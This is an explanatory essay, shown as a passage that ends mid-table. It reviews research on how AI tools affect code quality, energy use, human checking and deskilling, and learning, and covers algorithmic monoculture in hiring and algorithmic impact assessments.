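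Some teams seem to avoid part of the increase in complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data on agents and checked for shared files of instructions on how AI tools should work on a project. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Teams that write down instructions may be more careful in general, and the researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

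Warnings and complexity are proxies for the trouble code will cause, and studies that measure maintenance directly are more reassuring. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, found no reliable difference in how efficiently developers could later modify code that others had written with or without AI help. Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes. Over the whole study, 12% of the changes to AI files were bug fixes, compared with 17% for the human-written files. This could mean that the AI code was better, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand.

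DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a Google research programme, reports that adopting AI increases both the throughput of software delivery and its instability. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers who use the company's own platform, finds that bugs per developer rose by 54%, while completed tasks rose by 34% and completed epics, which are larger pieces of work, by 66%. Bugs per task therefore rose by about 15%, but bugs per epic fell by about 7%. A manager could use these figures to argue that quality had got worse or better, although there were more bugs to deal with in either case.

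Faros also reports that the median review time has increased fivefold and that 31% more changes go through without review. Meta has a similar shortage of reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change there contains about twice as much code as a year earlier, and that each developer submits 51% more changes. Each developer therefore produces roughly three times as much code, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

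The long-term effect on upkeep is still uncertain. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, suggests that companies track the share of developers' time that goes into new features rather than bugs and other upkeep. Shore, a former head of engineering, found that trends in this share took three to six months to appear. A company that judges a coding tool after its first month would see the initial gain in speed but little of the later upkeep.

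### Energy per answer and total energy

AI's total energy use is likewise the energy per answer multiplied by the number of answers. Suppose a company halves the energy its model needs for each answer. If people then ask 50% more questions, total energy use falls by a quarter instead of a half. Economists call this loss of expected savings a rebound effect. If people ask more than twice as many questions, total energy use rises. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines were increasing total coal use in this way.

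Making a language model more accurate can also increase the energy it uses per answer. Developers can often improve accuracy by having the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If the model writes ten times as much text, it uses very roughly ten times as much energy. Even if developers halved the energy used per word, each answer would still use about five times as much as before.

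Whether efficiency raises total energy use depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose that the price of an answer falls in line with the energy it needs, e, and that each 1% fall in price increases use by about ε%. Then

total energy ∝ e × e^(−ε) = e^(1 − ε).

If ε is 0.5, halving the energy per answer cuts the total by 29%. If ε is 1.5, it raises the total by 41%.

The rebound may be small, because electricity is only part of the price of an answer and people have limited time to read what a model writes. But AI agents can send requests all day without anyone reading the replies, so human attention limits demand much less than it used to. A rebound is also hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. If people use AI more because it has become more capable, total energy use can rise even though efficiency keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been. A rising total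 therefore doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, but it does mean that falling energy per answer is a poor guide to AI's effect on the power grid or the climate.

Code that AI writes quickly can take more computing power to run. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examined code at Google in C++, a programming language common in demanding systems. It found that AI-written code was associated with a 5–8% increase in the use of computing resources, partly because the code made more unnecessary copies of data. The developer saves time once, but the company pays for the extra computing every time the code runs. Some of this cost looks avoidable, because giving the models feedback about their typical faults reduced the targeted warnings by 11.1% and made the code more efficient.

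### When speed prevents harm

In many services, delay is the main harm. Suppose the office with the new system handles applications for a benefit instead of investigations, and that 10,000 people who are all entitled to it apply each week. With the old system, the office decides 1,000 applications and the queue grows by 9,000. With the new one, it decides them all but wrongly refuses 200 people and corrects only 100 of those refusals. A wrong refusal is worse than a week's wait, but the 100 left uncorrected would each have to be more than 90 times as bad to outweigh the shorter waits in the first week. By the second week, the old system's queue would have reached 18,000 people.

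The error rate, volume and review capacity are the same as before, but the effect on people whose cases the office doesn't reach is different. An applicant who waits goes without money, while someone who escapes a mistaken investigation loses nothing. So before speeding up a system, an organisation should ask whether the people whose cases it would then reach want a decision.

Medical emergencies are the clearest case for speed. In most strokes, a blocked artery deprives part of the brain of blood, and more tissue dies the longer the blockage lasts. Software that spots a likely blockage on a scan and alerts a specialist can therefore prevent disability, and a false alarm may take up only a few minutes of the specialist's time. But the benefit also depends on how quickly the rest of the hospital acts. If the patient then waits an hour for an operating room, a faster alert improves the software's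 metrics but does less to help the patient.

Speed is also safer when an organisation can exclude risky cases from the faster process. Meta responded to a shortage of reviewers with a system that approves low-risk code changes automatically and leaves the others to people. It blocks sources of automated changes that have caused incidents, and the company can pause it for any use that proves unsafe. Adams and colleagues report that Meta later reversed the automatically approved changes only a third as often as others, and that they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference is expected because the system handles the safest changes. A fairer test would be whether incidents fell across the whole company once reviewers had more time for difficult changes.

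What happens when nobody checks a case also matters. In Meta's system, a change that fails the automatic checks waits for a human reviewer. In Australia before Robodebt, if a benefit recipient could not explain a discrepancy, officers had to get the facts from the employer before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, a letter sent to an old address could be enough to create a debt.

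## How better systems change the people who use them

Many organisations ask staff to check an AI system's outputs before acting on them. Staff can miss errors when they have too many cases to check, but they may also miss them when they have plenty of time, because a system that is nearly always right gives them little reason to look closely. People who rely on a system may also lose the skill they need to spot its mistakes, or never gain it. Testing the system without its users doesn't reveal either effect.

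### Errors that remain after checking

If a system gets a share e of cases wrong and people catch a share c of those errors, then

final errors = e(1 − c).

Suppose a system gets 10% of cases wrong and staff catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of cases end up wrong. A new version gets 5% wrong, but staff have come to trust it and catch 10% of its errors, so 4.5% of cases end up wrong. Slightly more people get a wrong decision even though the system's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%.

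The break-even catch rate is 20%, because 5% × (1 − 0.2) = 4%. Staff can therefore become much less watchful before the improvement is lost. If the new version got at most 4% of cases wrong, it would do at least as well as the old one even if nobody checked it.

The catch rate can also fall when staff are as careful as ever, because a better system may stop making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. For example, the old version gets ten of 100 cases wrong, and staff catch six of those errors. If the new version corrects five of those six, staff catch one of the remaining five errors, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Final errors stay at 4%, so the improvement has only saved staff some work. Final errors rise only if staff miss errors they used to catch, or if the system makes new ones that they miss.

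### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to explain why people might check a better system less. A reviewer gains 1 from a correct decision and loses C from the effort of checking, which always reveals the right answer. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is wrong is greater than C. Suppose C is 0.1. If every output has a 15% chance of being wrong, the reviewer checks them all and no errors remain. If a better version reduces that chance to 8%, the reviewer checks nothing and 8% of decisions are wrong.

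The reviewer in this model acts sensibly, because saving effort matters more to them than avoiding mistakes, but the job applicant or benefit claimant who suffers from a mistake may not share that preference. The model also overstates how accurate human checkers are by assuming that they are always right when they try.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each one had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got advice from an AI tool that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

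| Tool's accuracy | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

(The figures are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.)

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool. It seems that the worse tool made people more careful and the better one left their effort roughly unchanged.

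The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's conclusion depends on a second measure, which gave recruiters more credit for correct decisions they felt confident about. Recruiters using the 75% tool scored higher on that measure, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

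Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the two tools in different words as well as different numbers (for example, one had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so the wording may have affected how recruiters behaved. Collins suggests a replication that mixes the descriptions, but nobody appears to have published one.

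Collins also takes the results as a reason to remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. Recruiters who used the 85% accurate tool were right 74% of the time, so the tool would have done better alone.

This exposes a gap in the formula e(1 − c), which counts the errors people catch but not the ones they add. If people reject a share w of the system's correct outputs, then

final errors = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

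With the almost perfect tool, nearly all the recruiters' errors came from rejecting correct advice, because they rejected about 15% of the tool's advice and it was almost always right. In the earlier example, suppose staff had also overruled 2% of the old version's correct outputs and stopped doing so once they trusted the new one. The final error rate would then have fallen from 5.8% to 4.5%. Checking a good system less closely can therefore help if the checking was doing more harm than good.

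### Doctors who go back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by drawing a box around suspicious areas on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used AI performed colonoscopies without it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95%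 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises these results.

In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers say that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the rate fell in several centres and among most of the doctors. It fell further in centres that had started with higher rates. That could mean skilled doctors had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to drop back by chance.

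The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. The season or the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods. If doctors preferred to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, for instance, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for several differences and the fall remained, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

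A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

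| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before AI.

The results of both trials can be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using the software. They also cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark polyps might search less thoroughly on a day without it, and then return to old habits.

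The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have depended on it. The phases always came in the same order, over months or years, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues mention another study in which detection without AI held steady for three years, but it has the same weakness.

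### Learning with an AI tool

For students and trainees, the question is whether they learn the skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

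The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of the chatbot that had safeguards. For that version, teachers supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the chatbot had instructions to give hints but never the full answer. The table shows average marks, calculated from the book group's average and the estimated effect of each chatbot.

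| Practised with | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by almost half and lowered exam marks by 17%. The safeguards removed nearly all of the loss. Pupils with the safeguarded chatbot more than doubled their practice marks but did no better in the exam than pupils with books. A school that judged the chatbots by practice marks would have thought both were excellent, and the pupils might have agreed. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded one overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

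The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks at why the ordinary chatbot did harm. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered pupils' practice marks. If pupils had studied and believed its wrong methods, its reasoning errors should also have carried over to the matching exam problems, but there was no sign that they did. Pupils were also no better at avoiding its arithmetic errors than its reasoning errors, though the arithmetic errors were quite easy to spot. Most pupils therefore seem to have simply copied the answers.

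These pupils hardly checked a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, perhaps because they didn't know how often it was wrong, or because checking was too much work. This complicates the idea that people check less because a system is reliable.

Pupils sat the exam straight after practice, so the trial does not show what they remembered weeks later. It also took place in one school, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percentage points.

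Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment on adults. They asked 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All the programmers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

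The group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to the summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference is 0.74 SD. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which people have to do when they check AI-written code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while they worked (a median of three, compared with one) and had to understand Trio to fix them.

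AI did not save a significant amount of time either, although four of the 26 programmers without it failed to finish the second task and everyone with it finished. Some people spent several minutes writing a question.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven people who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. However, the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the second group may have been keener to learn.

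The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and instructions to work fast. People who will need a library at work next month have more reason to learn it. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which need less human input than a chat assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells such tools, so the finding does little to serve the company's interests.

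*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials with conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. In one with 211 participants, people given access to an assistant later scored 0.27 SD higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had it. A set of trials with 1,222 participants found a loss of about 0.42 SD, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a third study, with 120 participants, students who had made unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

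Nearly all of these results fit the explanation that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to support it. Fan considers this likely but unproven, because experimenters have randomised which tools people get, not how much thinking they do. Fan also warns against drawing conclusions about whole populations, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use rarely record what people can do without it.

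### Whether the lost skill matters

Losing a skill arguably doesn't matter if the system is always available and better than the person. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division. But Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots cover far more of what people need to know than calculators do, and are much less reliable. Reliability is less of a concern now, since today's models are far better at school mathematics than GPT-4.

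The reply works best for a narrow task that an experienced person hands over completely. Recruiters who get worse at guessing mathematical ability from a CV have lost little if a tool does the job better and nobody needs them to check its guesses.

When a system is available only some of the time, whether patients gain overall depends on how often they have it. Suppose AI finds adenomas in six more examinations per hundred when it is on, and doctors who are used to it find them in six fewer when it is off. Patients gain overall if the software is on in more than half of examinations. If it is on in 99% of them, the lost skill hardly affects the average. This assumes that finding an extra adenoma does as much good as missing one does harm. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that AI mainly helps doctors find very small growths, and that nobody yet knows whether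 finding more of these prevents deaths from cancer.

The reply is weakest where people have to supervise the system or build on the skill later. A programmer who cannot find faults in code will catch few of an AI tool's errors, so losing that skill lowers c even if attention stays the same. A pupil who skips algebra will struggle with the maths that builds on it. Today's experienced staff mostly learned their jobs without AI, so their ability to check its work is weak evidence that people who train with it will be able to do the same.

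To decide whether workers in a particular job still need the skill to check a system's output, an employer would first need to compare the system alone, people alone and the two together on the same cases, counting serious and trivial errors separately. If the system alone makes the fewest errors of both kinds, there is little reason to preserve the skill for checking. If people improve the results, the employer can slip cases with known errors into their ordinary work and see whether the share they catch falls as the system improves.

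Measuring skill takes longer. An employer could introduce the system to randomly chosen teams first and test everyone, including new recruits, every few months with the system turned off. Testing people again after a few weeks without the system would show how quickly their skills recover, which the Polish and Norwegian studies did not establish.

The employer also needs to know what happens when the system fails. An office that sorts job applications can usually wait a day for its software to come back, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the plane immediately. Bastani and colleagues point out that America's aviation regulator has advised pilots to use autopilot less to stay in practice.

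## When everyone adopts the same accurate system

When competing employers buy the same system, its errors may fall on the same people at each of them. An employer could test the system thoroughly in its own offices and still miss this harm, because accuracy is an average over that employer's cases and doesn't show whether the errors affect the same people as other employers' errors.

Suppose two clinics each miss 10% of tumours, and their misses are unrelated. If a patient with a tumour visits both, the chance that both miss it is 1%. The clinics then buy the same AI tool, which misses 6% of tumours, and rely on it completely. Each clinic is now more accurate, but the chance that both miss the patient's tumour has risen from 1% to 6%.

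Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make ordinary decisions worse even when no such disaster occurs.

### Two firms and one algorithm

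In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The recruiters are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

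A simple example, adapted from *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, shows what can go wrong. Two firms are hiring from many applicants. One star is worth 10 to either firm, a runner-up is worth 3 and the rest are worth nothing. Each firm's recruiter always ranks the star and the runner-up in the top two, but in random order. The algorithm always ranks the star first and everyone else in random order. A firm hiring alone would get 10 using the algorithm and an average of 6.5 using its recruiter.

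| Rankings used | Firm 1's average hire | Firm 2's average hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 a recruiter | 7.5 | 4.75 | 12.25 |
| Both use the algorithm | 5 | 5 | 10 |

(The figures ignore the small chance that the algorithm happens to list the runner-up second.)

If only firm 1 uses the algorithm, it gets the star whenever it hires first and half the time when it hires second, because firm 2's recruiter may have preferred the runner-up. That gives firm 1 an average of 7.5, so it gains by switching. Firm 2 then gains by switching too, because its average rises from 4.75 to 5. Both firms end up worse off than when they started, and neither can do better by going back to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm.

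The case exaggerates the problem because the algorithm is useless at finding a second good candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a loss can also occur when the algorithm makes the same kind of errors as the recruiters, only fewer of them. Their theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list is better, on average, than the second name on the same list.
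- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

When the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own recruiter because, by the first condition, a fresh opinion is better than the second name on a shared list. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which the firm would do equally well with either. If both firms use the algorithm at that level, each does only as well as it would with its own recruiter against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than if both used recruiters. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms will choose it, and both will still be worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

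Economists call this pattern Braess's paradox, after the finding that a new road can slow every driver's journey. Greater accuracy does not always hurt the firms, since a perfect algorithm would find them the two best candidates.

The size of the loss depends on the errors. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both had used recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, so firms should use the most accurate ranking.

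### Competing services that converge

Companies can also converge without sharing an algorithm. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies providers that compete for users by predicting what each user needs. An example with music services is easier to follow than the paper's main example, which is abstract.

Three services each recommend one genre to listeners. They know only that 60% of listeners want pop and 40% want jazz. A single service would recommend pop and fail 40% of listeners. With three, two recommend pop and one recommends jazz, because jazz gives it 40% of the market, more than the one third it would get by also recommending pop. Every listener can find a service that recommends the genre they want.

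The services then get data that divide listeners into two equal groups. In the first group, 60% want jazz, and in the second, 80% want pop. The best single service would now fail only 30% of listeners. But in the second group, a service that recommended jazz would win just 20% of listeners, so all three recommend pop. The jazz fans in that group, who are 10% of all listeners, no longer have a service that suits them.

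More generally, with *m* equal services and two possible answers, some service will cater to a minority only if the minority makes up more than 1/*m* of the group. With two services, no minority can exceed the threshold of a half, so the paradox disappears and better predictions help users. With three services, competition still fails fewer listeners after the change (10%) than the best single service would (30%).

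The result assumes that users can tell which service is right for them and switch freely, and that providers care only about market share. The first assumption is reasonable for music, since listeners know whether they like a song, but a patient can't easily tell which of three diagnoses is correct. In simulations with less careful users and real image data, Jagadeesan and colleagues again found that better inputs sometimes left users worse off, but they did not test this in a real market.

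### The same number of jobs

Critics of monoculture worry most about the people it rejects. If every employer uses one algorithm, an applicant whom it underrates may have nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

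Using 90 different algorithms doesn't necessarily make it less likely that they all shut out the same person, because an applicant can miss out without coming last on every list. If each algorithm has a different favourite, someone they all rank second could go jobless. When three people compete for two jobs and all rankings are random, a given person has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether there is one shared ranking (two of the six possible orders) or two separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs).

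The same reasoning applies to social groups, unless something is known about the algorithms' biases. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, using the same one everywhere guarantees that a whole group goes without work, while using several may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but several together still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination by one algorithm may be easier to detect and correct than discrimination by several.

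They also question whether independent judgement has to come from separate systems. A single system could average the estimates of many algorithms, which is called ensembling. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, using an ensemble led to the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision drew on all the estimates instead of one.

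This answers Kleinberg and Raghavan in principle, but to build the ensemble from hiring managers' judgements, the vendor would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation. These judgements are also less independent than in the models. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents, so an applicant whom one manager treats unfairly may get the same treatment from the next.

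Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it produces too little information. Suppose the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate's profile. A platform that always shows the candidates who look best will stop showing that profile, and the mistake may never be discovered. Separate platforms would each give the candidate another chance to be noticed. An algorithm can therefore make the best choice each time, given the available information, and still leave everyone knowing less than they could.

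In simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms found good candidates more reliably than an ordinary shared one, though an ensemble also performed well. Large platforms already limit the problem by deliberately showing some results that look less promising.

### What a factor of two means

Robert Kleinberg and colleagues use the price of anarchy to measure how bad the firms' choices can be for them as a group. It is the best total the firms could achieve with the available rankings, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is a different person.) In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own ranking. In the two-firm case, the best total is 13 and the equilibrium total is 10, so the ratio is 1.3.

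They prove that the ratio is never above 2, however many firms and rankings there are. The proof compares the people whom the firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire in equilibrium. There are two possibilities:

- At least half the value of the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms would already have hired in equilibrium. The equilibrium then includes those people, so it is worth at least half as much.
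- More than half comes from people who would still be available. Each firm could then expect to do at least as well as hiring them by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

The bound limits the loss in the worst case and doesn't estimate the usual loss. The researchers call it reassuring, and it does rule out a collapse in the value of firms' hires. But firms could still lose almost half that value, and the researchers construct cases in which the loss approaches this limit as the number of firms grows.

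The guarantee also requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places everyone else. A ranking that systematically marks down one group can break this rule. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound rises from 2 to 5. With no limit on the bias, the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

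Another assumption is that no worker has negative value to a firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for workers who cost more than they produce, and then a shared algorithm can turn the firms' total gain into a total loss. Both papers add up only what the firms get, so they leave out what happens to the applicants.

### How often current models fail together

Firms that buy AI models from different companies may still get similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different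 companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

Some of this agreement may arise only because certain questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the only evidence that a question is hard is that many models get it wrong, so the analysis will treat a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. In the larger and more varied set of models, Jo and colleagues still found clusters that seemed to reflect who had built the models and how, which they take as evidence of some monoculture.

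For a person who needs a second opinion, how often models fail together matters more than why. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a wrong answer in the key would also make every model appear to fail that problem. Still, no method of voting or choosing among these models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on this test.

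Switching providers made errors only slightly more independent. In a smaller group of 15 models that Chen tested on a mixture of subjects, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models would affect hiring. They had 20 language models score real CVs, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

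When the researchers simulated the whole market, with a fixed number of jobs, the worst AI option for firms was for all of them to use the same randomly chosen model. Firms did best with the newest models from different companies, although these made more similar errors than a random selection of models. In this simulation, firms gained more from accuracy than from diversity. Applicants who found work did best when every firm used the same model, because they tended to get several offers and could choose the job they liked most.

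### Where shared errors still matter

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs works because one applicant's rejection leaves a place for another. The same is true of loans and college places, but not of many other decisions. If several banks use the same fraud model and it wrongly flags a customer, all of them may freeze her accounts, and nobody else benefits. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields have a different structure.

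A vendor might be able to reduce shared errors without lowering accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. A vendor could give different models to different customers, so a person wrongly flagged by one bank would have a better chance at the next. This would not help with cases that every available model gets wrong.

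Whether a shared system makes things worse also depends on how independent people's judgements were before they adopted it. The example of the two clinics assumes that their original errors were unrelated, which is unlikely if their doctors trained at the same hospital and struggle with the same faint shadows. If both clinics had already been missing the same 7% of tumours, a shared tool that missed 6% would have been better even for patients who sought a second opinion.

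## Impact assessment: how it works and whether it finds hidden harms

An impact assessment is a structured inquiry into whom an AI system may affect, how, and what the organisation deploying it will do in response. Organisations usually carry one out before deployment, so they can look for unmeasured harm before it occurs. Several governments now require one for some AI systems.

### The steps of an assessment

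Procedures differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same order. For the hypothetical tool that ranks benefit claims for checking, the department would:

1. Describe the system and its purpose, including what officials do to a claimant once the tool has flagged the claim.
2. Identify the people it affects, such as claimants, their children, their landlords and the staff who carry out the checks.
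3. List possible harms, such as missed rent, stress, or eligible people giving up their claims.
4. Judge how likely and how severe each harm is.
5. Choose safeguards, for example by continuing payments during a check.
6. Decide whether to go ahead, change the plan or drop it.
7. Publish the results, and repeat the exercise when the system or its use changes.

Judging how likely and how severe harms are can reveal harm that an accuracy score doesn't show. Suppose the department stops payments during each check, and one in ten of the families it checks needlessly then falls behind with the rent. The original tool leads to 40 needless checks a year, which would put four families in arrears. The more accurate version, run every month, leads to 300 a year, which would put 30 in arrears.

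Assessors rarely have such figures, so they often rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. But this gives a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a very unlikely death (1 × 5).

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report for the AI Now Institute in New York, adapted this approach to automated decision systems. It proposed that public agencies assess their own systems, tell the public about them, invite comments, let outside researchers study them, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

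Much of this would happen before the agency commits to a system, while the public can still object. The proposal also covers systems that agencies don't buy. For example, the data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the software less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues contrast their proposal with the data protection impact assessments in European privacy law, which are not shared with the public and have no built-in review by outside researchers.

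### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's impact assessment is a scored questionnaire. Federal departments must complete it for automated systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The rule applies to systems departments developed or bought since April 2020, but Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance exempts national security systems.

The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk.

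| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
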